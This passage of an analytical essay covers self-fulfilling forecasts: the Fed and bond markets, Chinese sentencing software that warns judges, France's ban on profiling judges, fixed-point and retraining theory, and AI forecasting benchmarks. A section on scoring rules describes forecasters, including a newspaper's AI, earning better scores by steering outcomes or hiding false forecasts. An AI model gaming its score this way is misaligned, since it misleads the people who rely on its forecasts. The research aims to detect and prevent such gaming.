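The third explanation would make the forecasts partly self-fulfilling. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, warned in the 1990s that a central bank that follows the markets too closely could end up like a dog chasing its own tail. *The Fed, the Bond Market, and Gradualism in Monetary Policy* (2018), by Jeremy Stein, a former Fed governor, and Adi Sunderam, develops a related argument. In their model, the Fed dislikes upsetting the bond market and therefore changes its rate in small steps. Investors learn to expect this. If they believe that the Fed at first makes only half of the change it wants, they treat a quarter-point rise as a sign of a half-point one. The bond market then moves about as much as if the Fed had made the whole change at once, so the Fed gains nothing by delaying.

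The close match between forecasts and decisions cannot confirm this theoretical result, because good communication would produce the same match. Better evidence would come from meetings where the committee privately preferred one decision while markets expected another. The Fed publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years, so researchers can look for members who changed their position to avoid surprising markets.

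Central banks surprise markets when a warning would defeat the policy. In January 2015 the Swiss National Bank abruptly stopped holding down the franc against the euro and cut its interest rate at the same time. If it had announced the change a week earlier, traders would have rushed to buy francs before the price rose, at the bank's expense.

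## Courts that adopt predictions and laws that restrict them: China and France

Unlike the Fed, which watches traders' forecasts, Chinese courts run their own prediction software and show its output to judges before they rule. France has made it a crime to use judges' names to forecast their decisions.

Both policies respond to the fact that the result of a case depends partly on who hears it. *量刑自由裁量权的边界* ("The limits of sentencing discretion"; 吴, 2021) examined almost 50,000 Beijing judgments on theft, fraud, robbery, assault and traffic offences, and found that the judge's identity explained 5% to 11% of the differences in sentences. Most judges stayed close to the collective pattern, but a small minority departed from it markedly, some of them for several kinds of crime. 吴 proposes that courts respect the discretion of the majority and use algorithms to find and correct the outliers.

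### What the Chinese software does

A district court in Shandong province introduced sentencing software in 2006, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *China*, an overview of AI in the country's criminal justice system. A national programme called Smart Courts followed in the 2010s. In *Algorithmic Control and Judicial Conformity*, Luo (2026) attributes the programme to the courts' caseload of millions a year and to the Communist Party's view that judges' freedom to interpret the law was a political risk.

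The most common tool searches a database of past judgments for cases that resemble the one before the judge. Others also suggest a result. In a drunk-driving case, for example, a judge might enter the driver's blood alcohol level and the cost of the damage, and the software would display the average sentence in similar cases. Shanghai's 206 system, which prosecutors and judges use, bases its suggestions on more than 50 facts, including the suspect's work history and whether the victim has forgiven the suspect, according to *When Algorithms Meet Justice* (Wu and Lin, 2026).

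Some courts also compare the judge's draft sentence with a predicted one. The Diplomat (2019) described a few courts' attempts to develop such a check, called an "abnormal judgment warning". The high court of Jiangsu province now has a platform that reads the case file, predicts a sentence, and issues a warning if the judge's sentence differs from the prediction by more than a fixed threshold. Suppose the threshold is 30%, the prediction is 20 months and the judge's draft is 28 months. The draft is 40% above the prediction, so the judge gets a warning.

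Luo, who did fieldwork in Chinese courts, reports that judges must then justify the departure to the court's leadership before they can proceed. Some platforms propose a correction automatically. One provincial high court described the change to Luo as going from "person-watching-person to algorithm-watching-person". Luo's account is good evidence that the procedure exists, but not that every court follows it, because courts differ in their equipment, according to the Blavatnik School.

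### What the rules require

The Supreme People's Court, China's highest court, issued national guidance on similar cases in July 2020. Supreme People's Court Monitor's *Supreme People's Court's new guidance on similar case search* (2020), a post on a specialist blog, explains that judges must search for similar cases when the relevant legal principles are unclear or conflicting, when someone proposes referring the case to a meeting of judges or the court's adjudication committee, or when the court president or a division head tells them to. The guidance does not require a search in every case, but a court can go beyond the national minimum because its president can order more searches.

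Judges start their search with the "guiding cases" selected by the Supreme People's Court. They then check that court's other decisions, those of the provincial high court, and finally those of their own and other higher courts. They record the search in a report that the parties and their lawyers usually cannot see. If a party cites a guiding case, the judgment must state whether the court followed it and why. Despite this requirement, courts left about two-thirds of such citations unanswered between 2019 and 2021.

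*The Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2022, bars AI from deciding any case in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. It allows AI output to be used only as a reference and gives every user the right to decline it. It also directs courts to develop warnings for judgments that deviate from the usual standard, and lists these warnings under court management rather than help for judges.

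These provisions are consistent if the judge's superior is the one who uses the warning. A judge may be free to ignore a suggested sentence but still have to explain the departure to a court president who has seen the warning. This is an inference from the text and from Luo's account. Supreme People's Court Monitor notes that Chinese judges already try to limit their personal risk under a system that holds them responsible for their decisions, so many may prefer to avoid having to explain a departure.

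### How much judges use it, and to what effect

In 2022 Stephen Chen of the *South China Morning Post* reported that the Supreme People's Court claimed AI had a role in every verdict. That role could be as small as sorting documents. Zheng reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that judges in Shenzhen handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than in 2024. The city's system, which uses large language models, covers 85 procedures from filing to drafting, and courts in dozens more cities are due to adopt it.

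The figures come from the Shenzhen court itself and measure only speed. They work out to about three cases per judge every working day. A judge with that caseload has little time to justify an unusual sentence in writing, so the software may encourage conformity even where the rules leave the judge free to decide otherwise.

Wu and Lin's data from Shanghai's prosecutors come closer to measuring an effect on decisions. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI help and 65.6% of those recommended without it. Cases with AI help also took 23% less time.

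The ten-point gap has several possible causes. The system may have helped prosecutors anticipate what the judge would have done anyway, or prosecutors may have used it more for simple cases. The judge may also have consulted the same system. If it suggested 14 months to both of them, their agreement is little evidence that 14 months is right. Nobody assigned cases to the system at random, so we cannot separate these explanations with this data.

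Prosecutors may also use the predictions to negotiate guilty pleas. In 87% of Chinese criminal cases, the accused pleads guilty in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor may show a suspect a predicted sentence of three to five years and offer to recommend the lower end for a guilty plea. If the suspect agrees and the judge accepts the recommendation, the sentence falls within the predicted range partly because of the prediction. Defence lawyers have no access to the system and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it, so they can hardly tell a client whether the prediction is sound.

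### How conformity raises measured accuracy

Predicting a sentence is much harder than predicting the charge. In a table of earlier research, *The Judge Variable* (Zambrano, 2025) lists one model that named the correct charge in 98% of cases from a large Chinese dataset but the correct sentence category in only 65%. A court warning system that predicted sentences no more accurately than this research model would flag many drafts that had nothing wrong with them.

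Suppose judges draft sentences in 100 theft cases, and 70 of the drafts are sound and fall within the model's threshold. The other 30 trigger a warning. In 15 of these, the judge has a good reason to depart from the pattern, such as a fact the model does not use. In the other 15, the judge has been arbitrarily harsh or lenient, and the model's figure is better.

| Drafts that judges change after a warning | Model's measured accuracy | Sound sentences |
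|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 85 |
| Only the 15 arbitrary ones | 85% | 100 |
| Only the 15 with a good reason | 85% | 70 |
| All 30 | 100% | 85 |

The model is 85% accurate in both the best and the worst outcomes for defendants. If judges follow every warning, the model becomes perfectly accurate, but the number of sound sentences is the same as if there had been no warnings. The model is no better at applying the law in the last row of the table than in the first. The Supreme People's Court's technology plan for 2021 to 2025 called for at least 90% accuracy in software that assists judges. A court could reach that target by improving the software or by pressing its judges to agree with it.

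The next model would then learn from the conforming sentences. With fewer departures in the data, its predictions would look more certain, and a judge who departed from them would look more unusual. This is a form of the legal endogeneity that Alexander feared from lawyers' use of prediction tools, but here the pressure acts directly on the judge.

The evidence that Chinese judges conform comes mainly from interviews. Judges at one Jiangsu court told Luo that a system that drafts whole judgments offered "multiple-choice justice". Luo finds that judges start from the recommended outcome and then look for precedents to support it. Wu and Lin similarly saw that prosecutors found it very hard to depart from a number once it was on the screen. Luo, Wu and Lin do not count how many sentences changed. The courts could find out by comparing the drafts that triggered warnings with the final judgments,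 but that would miss judges whose first drafts already used a figure chosen to avoid a warning.

Wu and Lin suggest that judges should form an initial opinion before they consult the AI. If courts recorded those opinions, they could also measure the model's accuracy against opinions it had not influenced. 王 (2025), in *论人工智能时代量刑规范化的实体进路* ("A substantive approach to standardising sentencing in the age of AI"), makes the more basic objection that a precisely predicted sentence is not necessarily just. The paper also warns that software meant to assist judges may come to dominate them.

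### The French ban

In France, people outside the courts scrutinised judges' rulings statistically. In 2016 the lawyer Michaël Benesty published analyses of how individual administrative judges had ruled in asylum and deportation cases. Some presiding judges had rejected nearly every appeal, while colleagues in the same court had rejected far fewer.

Since March 23, 2019, French law has forbidden anyone to reuse the names of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their professional practices. Zambrano gives the maximum penalty as five years in prison and a fine of €300,000. The law still allows people to predict the outcome of a case from its facts or to compare whole courts.

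The Constitutional Council, which reviews French legislation, upheld the ban that month. It reasoned that profiles of judges could expose them to pressure or lead litigants to choose courts strategically, and so interfere with how the justice system works.

Another argument for the ban is that statistics about individual judges can mislead. A judge who rejects 95% of appeals may be severe or may receive weaker cases, and a published ranking would damage the judge's reputation either way. It can also be hard to tell whose decision a ruling was. Stiglitz notes that the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, does not allow dissents, so a ruling may carry the name of a presiding judge who opposed it.

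One argument against the ban is that people whose right to stay in the country depends on the judge have a strong interest in knowing whether similar applicants are treated alike, and comparing judges is the obvious way to find out. The ban also doesn't restrict what lawyers learn from experience. A lawyer who has appeared before the same judges for twenty years can still advise a client on those judges' habits, while someone new to the court cannot buy a tool that would supply the same information.

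吴's proposal would give a Chinese court's managers the statistics on its outlying judges, while the French law tries to keep such statistics from everyone. Litigants do not get to see them in either country.

### What judge-specific models reveal

Zambrano's study of appeals about where a child should live after the parents separate shows what is at stake in the French ban. The Civil Code lists factors for courts to consider in these cases but gives no rule for weighing them. Zambrano used 18,937 rulings on individual children from 10,306 cases, mostly decided between 2007 and 2017, before the ban. The rulings came from JURICA, a database of appeal court decisions that Zambrano could search through a university subscription, and Zambrano warns that the collection may be incomplete.

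To comply with the law, Zambrano replaced the judges' names with ordinary seven-letter words and processed the names separately from the outcomes. A language model extracted facts from each decision, such as what each parent had asked for and whether there was a history of abuse. Zambrano then trained one model for each of the 13 presiding judges with the most rulings, using a few hundred rulings per judge, and a general model on nearly 12,000 rulings by all the other judges.

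The best models trained on individual judges reached an F1 score of 93%, compared with 83% for the general model. A model trained on one judge did not work well for another. Zambrano concludes that judges have stable personal patterns and that which judge decides a case measurably affects the result.

The gap probably overstates the effect. Zambrano tested on a fifth of each judge's rulings, only about 60 for the judges with the fewest, so the highest of the 13 scores will partly reflect luck. Many cases involved siblings, who usually go to the same parent, so if one sibling was in the training data and another in the test data, the score would partly reflect memorization. The judges also sat in different cities, where families and local habits may differ. Randomly assigning similar cases to judges in the same court would give better evidence.

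The facts also came from the decisions themselves, which is the same problem that inflated prediction scores for the Strasbourg court. It probably affects models of individual judges most, because each judge has a personal way of justifying a result. Zambrano checked the language model against a human reader only for the outcomes, and checking the facts this way would not remove the problem.

The study's pseudonyms may not conceal the judges' identities. It lists the city and years of service of each of the 13 judges, and one of them accounts for 549 of the 598 rulings from a single court. Lawyers who practised there could probably identify that judge, so replacing names may comply with the wording of the ban without achieving its purpose.

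### Controlling the information instead

A court can make its judges harder to predict without criminal penalties. Stiglitz suggests that courts manage prediction through what they publish and when, beginning with the names of the judges who will hear a case. US federal appeals courts, which normally sit in panels of three, already differ in when they announce those names. The D.C. Circuit does so about two months before oral argument, partly in the hope that some parties will settle. The Eighth Circuit gives about a month's notice, many others give a week or two, and the Fourth, Seventh and Federal Circuits announce the names only on the morning of the argument.

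Knowing the panel can have a large effect on forecasts. If half of a court's panels would give an appellant an 80% chance of winning and the other half a 40% chance, a forecaster who does not know the panel should put the chance at 60%, and will be right 60% of the time by always picking the appellant. A forecaster who knows the panel can pick the appellant with the first kind and the other side with the second. That forecaster will be right 80% of the time with the first kind and 60% with the second, or 70% overall. The court decides how long the parties can bargain with the better forecast by choosing when to announce the panel.

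Courts could also issue unsigned opinions, which would give models less data on each judge, or stop publishing dissents. Several European courts do both, including the Court of Justice of the European Union, and Germany's Federal Constitutional Court published no dissents until 1971. Of the three measures, only these two would work at the US Supreme Court, where all nine justices normally hear every case. Without signed votes, Stiglitz could not have trained the model that beat the crowd in the 2024 term.

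Stiglitz recognises that withholding dissents would be a dramatic step in the United States and that unsigned opinions might change the decisions as well as the forecasts. Unsigned opinions would also make it harder to hold a judge to account, much as the Fed's secrecy about its stress-test models made errors harder to challenge. Changing when a court names its panel would be far less disruptive and easy to reverse. Researchers could easily study the effect by comparing settlement rates before and after.

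South Korea is still deciding how its courts will use prediction. In December 2025 its Supreme Court adopted a staged roadmap for judicial AI that includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending. In *Governing adjudication with AI*, Choi and Oh (2026) reviewed Korean research on predicting judgments and found that no study had authors from both engineering and law, and that none of the legal research evaluated a Korean model.

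Choi and Oh want the courts to settle rules for data access, and to test simple models whose reasoning lawyers can follow, before they deploy anything. They also argue that a model should predict guilt, the applicable provision and the sentence separately. A Taiwanese study in Zambrano's review shows the need for this, because it put acquittals in the same category as prison terms of under four months. Its model could therefore predict prison for someone the court acquitted and still be counted as correct.

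### Whether forecasts displace judgment

Christopher Markou argues that predicting court decisions threatens adjudication, even if the forecasts are accurate and unbiased. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Markou on Judged in Advance* (2026), law depends on people acting first and a court judging them later, with public reasons. Markou argues that once lawyers use probabilities to choose cases and negotiate settlements, the forecast takes effect before any judgment, and managing expectations replaces giving reasons. He regards this as a loss of freedom because people no longer act before they are judged.

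In a 2018 passage that Stiglitz quotes, the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt made the related point that legal prediction uses the arguments of lawyers and judges but "does not add its own arguments". A model may estimate that a claim has a 30% chance of success without giving the claimant any reason to accept that the claim is bad, or the next court any argument to agree or disagree with.

The opposing argument starts from the value of knowing the law in advance. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart, Lon Fuller and Joseph Raz all held that law must be able to guide conduct, and Fuller told a story about a king whose subjects complained that they could not act on rules they learned only afterwards. Sixth Tone's *Ordering the Courts* applies this to China, quoting Holmes's definition of law as prophecy and defending the search for similar cases by arguing that citizens should be able to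 predict a court's decisions from its past ones.

The law has guided me if I can predict from the statute and earlier rulings that a court will enforce my contract, but not if I can predict it only because I know which judge will sit. Stiglitz uses predictability to measure how well law guides people and finds criminal procedure the hardest area to predict. But the Supreme Court's June cases were the easiest to predict, largely because the justices divided along familiar political lines, so a high predictability score can also be a sign that the written law mattered less.

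The Chinese warnings may make sentences more uniform, but the parties cannot see the system's predictions or the judge's search report. As a result, much of the added predictability benefits the court's managers and prosecutors. Publishing the predictions and reports would better support the rule-of-law argument, but it would also give defendants the kind of forecast that Markou objects to.

Events never followed Markou's order as strictly as the abstract implies. Parties settled cases based on their lawyers' predictions long before there was software, and even the forecasts in Mexico City left most workers' expectations unchanged. But software could change how many cases settle this way. Stiglitz worries less about a landmark case settling than about thousands of ordinary ones, in which courts refine a rule by explaining why it does not quite fit new facts. If accurate forecasts led the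 parties to settle most ordinary cases, courts would publish fewer reasons and the models would have less training data. Stiglitz suggests that the forecasts might then get worse, the parties would misjudge more cases, and some of the litigation would return.

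## Whether a forecast can be accurate when it changes the result

Stiglitz's cycle of settlements and worsening forecasts might level off or keep repeating. Any forecast that people react to raises the same problem, because revising the forecast to allow for their reaction will cause a different reaction. Morgenstern thought this made accurate public forecasts of the economy generally impossible. In 1954 two papers proved that an accurate public forecast can exist.

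### Why some forecast comes true

In *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), Grunberg and Modigliani analysed forecasts of a commodity's price, while Herbert Simon analysed election polls that influence voters. Their argument also applies to forecasts of an agency's decisions. If q(f) is the chance that the agency approves an application once applicants have seen the forecast f, then the forecast is stable if q(f) = f.

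Suppose applicants who see no forecast prepare carefully, and the agency approves 80% of their applications. An encouraging forecast makes them complacent, so that

q(f) = 0.8 − 0.5f

If the forecaster publishes the historical rate of 80%, only 40% succeed. If the forecaster publishes 40%, 60% succeed. The stable forecast is 53.3%, because 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.533 = 0.533.

A stable forecast exists whenever q is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the chance of approval jump. At a forecast of 0%, the actual chance can't be lower than the forecast, and at 100% it can't be higher. Because the chance never jumps, it must equal the forecast at some forecast from 0% to 100%. The 1954 papers used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this reasoning to several quantities at once, such as the chances that a plaintiff will win, lose or settle.

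Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty was making a correct private prediction. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a public forecaster also has to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. If only half of the applicants believed it and the rest prepared as carefully as before, q(f) would be 0.8 − 0.25f, and the stable forecast would be 64% instead of 53.3%. A stable forecast may not exist in more complicated settings. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even a well-behaved model economy may have no statistically correct public prediction, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

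### Whether retraining finds the stable forecast

A forecaster who doesn't know q can publish a forecast, see what share of applications the agency approves, and publish that share next time. Operators do much the same when they retrain a model on its latest data. With the complacent applicants, repeating these steps leads to the stable forecast.

Repeatedly revising the forecast to match the chance it produces fails if applicants react more strongly. Suppose the chance of the predicted outcome, given a forecast f, is q(f) = 1.1 − 1.2f, limited to between 0 and 1. The stable forecast is 50%, but a forecaster who starts at 60% moves further from it with each revision, until the forecast alternates between 0% and 100%.

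| Forecast | When q(f) = 0.8 − 0.5f | When q(f) = 1.1 − 1.2f |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| After 1 refit | 0.4 | 0.38 |
| After 2 refits | 0.6 | 0.644 |
| After 3 refits | 0.5 | 0.327 |
| After 4 refits | 0.55 | 0.707 |
| Later | Settles at 0.533 | Alternates between 0 and 1 |

By the ninth refit, the forecast in the last column is 0%, and the agency then approves everyone. The next forecast is 100%, and the agency approves no one. Every later forecast is also as wrong as possible, although a correct forecast exists.

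Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the penalty for errors, and β is the most that the penalty's slope can change when the parameters or the data change by one unit. In words, retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to the model, compared with how sharply the penalty rises as the model moves away from the best one for any given data.

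In the agency example, the only parameter is f. The penalty is (y − f)², where y is 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal, so γ and β both equal 2 and the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side, ε, is the steepness of q, so the condition is that the slope of q must be between −1 and 1. Each refit halves the distance to the stable forecast if the slope is −0.5, and increases it by a fifth if the slope is −1.2.

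Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe this theorem as an algorithmic counterpart to the 1954 result, since it gives a way to find the stable forecast as well as proving that one exists. The method can be slow. A slope of −0.95 meets the condition, but 60% of the original error would remain after ten refits. If an operator retrained a court model once a year, the judges or the law would probably change long before the model settled.

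Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, show that retraining converges in more cases when it uses data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one. If the forecaster facing the stronger reaction averages the last two approval rates, the forecasts run 0.6, 0.38, 0.512, 0.565, 0.454, 0.489 and settle at 0.5. But the model then adjusts more slowly to outside changes, such as a new statute.

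### The forecast that scores best

A stable forecast is correct, but it may not get the best score. Suppose officials see the forecasts, and a higher forecast makes the predicted outcome more likely, so that q(f) = 0.2 + 0.6f. The slope is 0.6, so retraining leads to the stable forecast of 50%.

| Published forecast | Actual chance of approval | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
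| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only forecast in the table that matches the resulting success rate has the worst Brier score. A forecaster whose pay depends on that score earns more by announcing 0% or 100%. Out of 100 applicants, 80 succeed after a forecast of 100% and 20 succeed after a forecast of 0%. Each forecast is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it scores better because it pushes officials towards one decision, which makes the outcome easier to predict. Both forecasts get the same score, so the score gives the forecaster no reason to prefer that 80 applicants succeed rather than 20.

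The gap can be smaller. With the complacent applicants, the best-scoring forecast is 52.5%, which leads to an approval rate of 53.75%, so the forecaster gains almost nothing by misreporting. Perdomo and colleagues show that the best-scoring and stable models must be close together if the data respond only weakly to the model, so in these examples the two forecasts can differ by at most the size of q's slope.

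It is also harder to show that a forecast scores best. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that an operator can check whether a model is stable using only the data the model produces. To show that it scores best, the operator would need to know how every alternative model would do on the data it would have produced, and no agency could try them all.

The way people react to a forecast can also make several different forecasts correct. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money partly on the basis of the forecast. Under the paper's formula for the chance of a run, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct if published. Retraining from a forecast of 50% leads to 10%, and retraining from 70% leads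 to 90%, so the chance of a run may depend on the initial forecast. However, the forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected Brier score by announcing that a run is certain. The chance of a run is then about 95%, giving an expected score of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the honest forecast of 10%.

### Changing how forecasters are rewarded

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters who cannot influence the outcome maximize their expected score by reporting what they believe. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such rule guarantees honesty when forecasts affect the outcome. For every strictly proper rule, there is some reaction to the forecast under which the best-scoring forecast is not stable, even when only one stable forecast exists. If the reaction is smooth and has no special form, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly stable unless it is as extreme as possible.

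With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast can miss the actual chance by up to half the slope of q, so a slope of 0.4 allows an error of 20 percentage points. Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random reactions with five possible outcomes and found that errors of more than 5% to 10% were common. They drew those reactions at random, so the simulations cannot show how large the errors would be for a real court or agency.

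Some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast as close as desired to a stable one, but only for events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecaster's influence. These rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might win millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one-half. No proper scoring rule can achieve this for events with three or more outcomes. Many official decisions, including the FDA's, have at least three possible outcomes.

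*Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions* describes another approach, which is to train the forecaster not to take its own influence into account. Training normally adjusts a model's forecasts in whichever direction improves its score, even when the improvement comes from changing the outcome. A stop-gradient blocks that part of the calculation, so training treats the outcome as if the forecast did not affect it. In the example of officials who lean towards the forecast, a model trained this way moves towards 50% instead of towards 0% or 100%. If there are several stable forecasts, however, the one it reaches depends on its starting point and the details of training. The model has no incentive to either choose or avoid the forecast that causes a bank run.

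Prediction markets can have a similar effect. Oesterheld and colleagues model a market and show that prices end up close to a stable forecast if each trader has little influence. That condition is doubtful for markets as small as Kalshi's biotech contracts.

A forecaster could also be asked what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, and be rewarded only when the forecast stays hidden. It then gains nothing by influencing the result. But if the forecast is published, it may not match the actual result. For the complacent applicants, the correct answer is 80%, and publishing it would cut the approval rate to 40%. The forecast can still be useful as long as readers understand that it describes what would happen if nobody saw it.

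*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), which deals with forecasts of what would happen under each of several possible actions, proposes making forecasters compete so that one gains only what another loses. Suppose an applicant's chance is 5% if the application stays as it is and 50% if the applicant amends it. A forecaster working alone can truthfully give 5% for the unchanged application and falsely give 4% for the amended one. The applicant then sees no point in amending, so the false forecast is never tested. The agency probably refuses the unchanged application, and the forecaster can expect an excellent Brier score of about 0.05.

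A rival can expose the dishonest forecaster by giving the true 50%. If the applicant amends on the rival's advice, the rival's expected score is 0.25, which is better than the dishonest forecaster's 0.46. Without a rival, the applicant would sometimes have to choose an action at random so that every forecast could be tested, and would occasionally file the weaker application on purpose. But competition works only if the forecasters are different, because two copies of the same model would tie whatever they forecast and neither would gain by being accurate.

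### Calibration when forecasts have influence

When people react to forecasts in certain ways, no forecast is stable. Suppose applicants hire a lawyer only if the forecast chance of approval is below 50%, and the agency approves every application prepared by a lawyer and refuses the rest. A forecast below 50% then leads to approval, and a forecast of 50% or more leads to refusal. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever.

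In 2025 Perdomo proved that an efficient procedure can find forecasts that are calibrated in a certain sense, however abruptly outcomes respond to them. The procedure handles cases one at a time and keeps a record of its errors. If its forecasts near 40% have been too low and those near 60% too high, it chooses a figure in between, where the errors cancel out. Once it has seen enough cases, it makes each new forecast with a rule picked at random from those it used along the way. The remaining error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes four times as many cases. The procedure is therefore feasible for an office that decides thousands of patent applications, but not for a court that decides 60 cases a year.

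The forecaster could randomly give half of the applicants who hire lawyers a forecast of 49.9% and the other half 50%. The agency would approve everyone in one half and no one in the other. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, all of these forecasts would be 50%, which would match the share of applicants approved. Perdomo's proof covers checks of this kind, which treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike. A check that separated 49.9% from 50% would show that both forecasts were badly wrong.

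Calibration is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts did any good. The 50% forecast for the officials who lean towards it is also calibrated, yet it has the worst possible Brier score. Perdomo notes that someone who sees only the forecasts and outcomes might think a calibrated forecaster had no influence and was simply very good at forecasting.

The proof also assumes that forecasts affect outcomes but not the cases themselves. It therefore does not cover plaintiffs dropping claims or patent applicants rewriting drafts, two of the best-documented reactions to forecasts and expectations of official decisions.

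### Accurate models that cause harm

A simple medical example shows that a prediction can be accurate without being beneficial. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that gives radiotherapy to every patient with end-stage cancer and wants to treat fewer of them. It builds a model that predicts survival from how fast a tumour grows, and treats only the patients with the best outlook. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse outlook, so they lose the treatment, even though their tumours respond better to it.

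Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing tumours. With treatment, 70 of the first group and 50 of the second survive for six months. Without treatment, only 30 of the second group do. When the hospital adopts the model and stops treating the second group, 20 more patients die within six months, yet the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients, rises from 0.60 to 0.70. The AUC rises because withholding treatment from patients who were already expected to do worse widens the difference in survival that the model predicts.

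A higher AUC can also accompany better results for patients. If the hospital had previously treated no one, and the treatment helped the patients it selected, both their survival and the AUC would rise. Interpreting the change requires knowing what the hospital did before and whether the model predicts a good outcome or a bad one. An agency that reports only that its model has become more accurate likewise omits what it did before and which kind of outcome the model predicts.

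van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its use, it made no difference to outcomes. Either the hospital treated everyone as before, or it changed the treatment only where treatment has no effect. In the example, the model gave patients with fast-growing tumours a 50% chance of survival and only 30% survived, so a check of calibration would reveal that something had changed. But if the hospital retrained the model, it would predict 30%, the hospital would continue to withhold treatment, and the forecasts would be calibrated again. The model would then be stable, accurate and harmful.

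The proof assumes that the same mix of patients arrives before and after the hospital adopts the model. Selection effects violate this assumption, so a model can stay calibrated on the applications an agency decides even when its forecasts have changed who gets a decision.

### How real institutions react

Official procedures often include thresholds, which can make reactions abrupt. On the sentencing platform in Jiangsu, a slightly different prediction can determine whether a judge gets a warning and changes the sentence. Similarly, no price for the failing bank's bond was correct, because the supervisor either rescued the bank or did nothing. Abrupt reactions matter less when the outcome depends on many people with different thresholds than when it depends on a single judge or supervisor. If some applicants hire a lawyer at a forecast of 70% and others only at 30%, the overall approval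 rate changes gradually, and a stable forecast is likely to exist.

Delay is a problem even when reactions are smooth, because the basic theory doesn't account for it. Fybish and Susnjak note that feedback may become visible only after people have used a model for some time. If the complacent applicants took a while to start relying on the forecasts, a forecast of 80% would look perfect at first but later lead to an approval rate of 40%. The operator might blame a change at the agency, because the model wouldn't have changed.

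Kurt Rothschild studied a similar delay in 1964, using a model in which farmers decide how much to grow before they know the price. Palacio-Vera reports that if the market is stable and public forecasts are perfect, the price swings less and less until it settles, but that with imperfect forecasts it never reaches equilibrium. Companies that plan drug trials years before an FDA decision are in a similar position, though nobody has measured whether forecasts cause such swings in drug development.

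People who want a particular forecast may also change the model's inputs. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who altered details such as their number of open credit lines to look less likely to default. Repeated retraining converged on a stable model when these changes were hard enough to make. Deleting a word such as "auction" from a patent application takes almost no effort, so a model that relied on such words could prompt large changes in wording each time its operator retrained it. The simulation also assumed that applicants' changes did not affect whether they repaid. But patent applicants may narrow their claims, which can change the decision as well as the forecast.

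## How to test an AI forecaster whose forecasts people act on

In most tests of AI forecasters, many competitors predict future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Nobody knows the answers in advance, so leakage cannot inflate the scores. By late 2026 the best AI systems were about level with the best human forecasters on these tests. But the tests assume that forecasts do not change the events, and lawyers and agencies want forecasts so they can act on them.

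### Live questions and tournaments

ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 50, and one who is always certain and right scores 100. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the scores for the autumn: 68.9 for a typical superforecaster, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models without special tuning. Someone who gave a 68.9% chance to each event in a series, all of which happened, would score 68.9, which is a Brier score of about 0.097.

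The superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems have answered different ones since, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for question difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to the "frozen human baseline". The objection is sound, although Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services.

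It does not apply to Metaculus, a forecasting platform that asks people and bots the same questions in the same months. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be luck. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in a separate Metaculus competition, a bot was in first place on August 20, 2026, and bots held three of the top five places.

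An accurate system may still add little to what its users could find elsewhere. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, and competitors receive the market price along with the question. Dominus (2026) found in *The Copier Line* that 442 of the forecasters with enough results to test had done worse than that price. None had clearly beaten it, after allowing for the number of forecasters tested. Harford notes that AI systems are also only as good as the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions.

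In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It did not need to hide them from the people who would determine the outcomes. A typical question asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter, and Tesla would not build more cars because of a forecast. The tournament also scored every competitor against the same outcome, so its results could not have shown whether a forecast had influenced that outcome. A test with this limitation is reasonable for questions about Tesla, but not for forecasts sent to applicants about their own cases.

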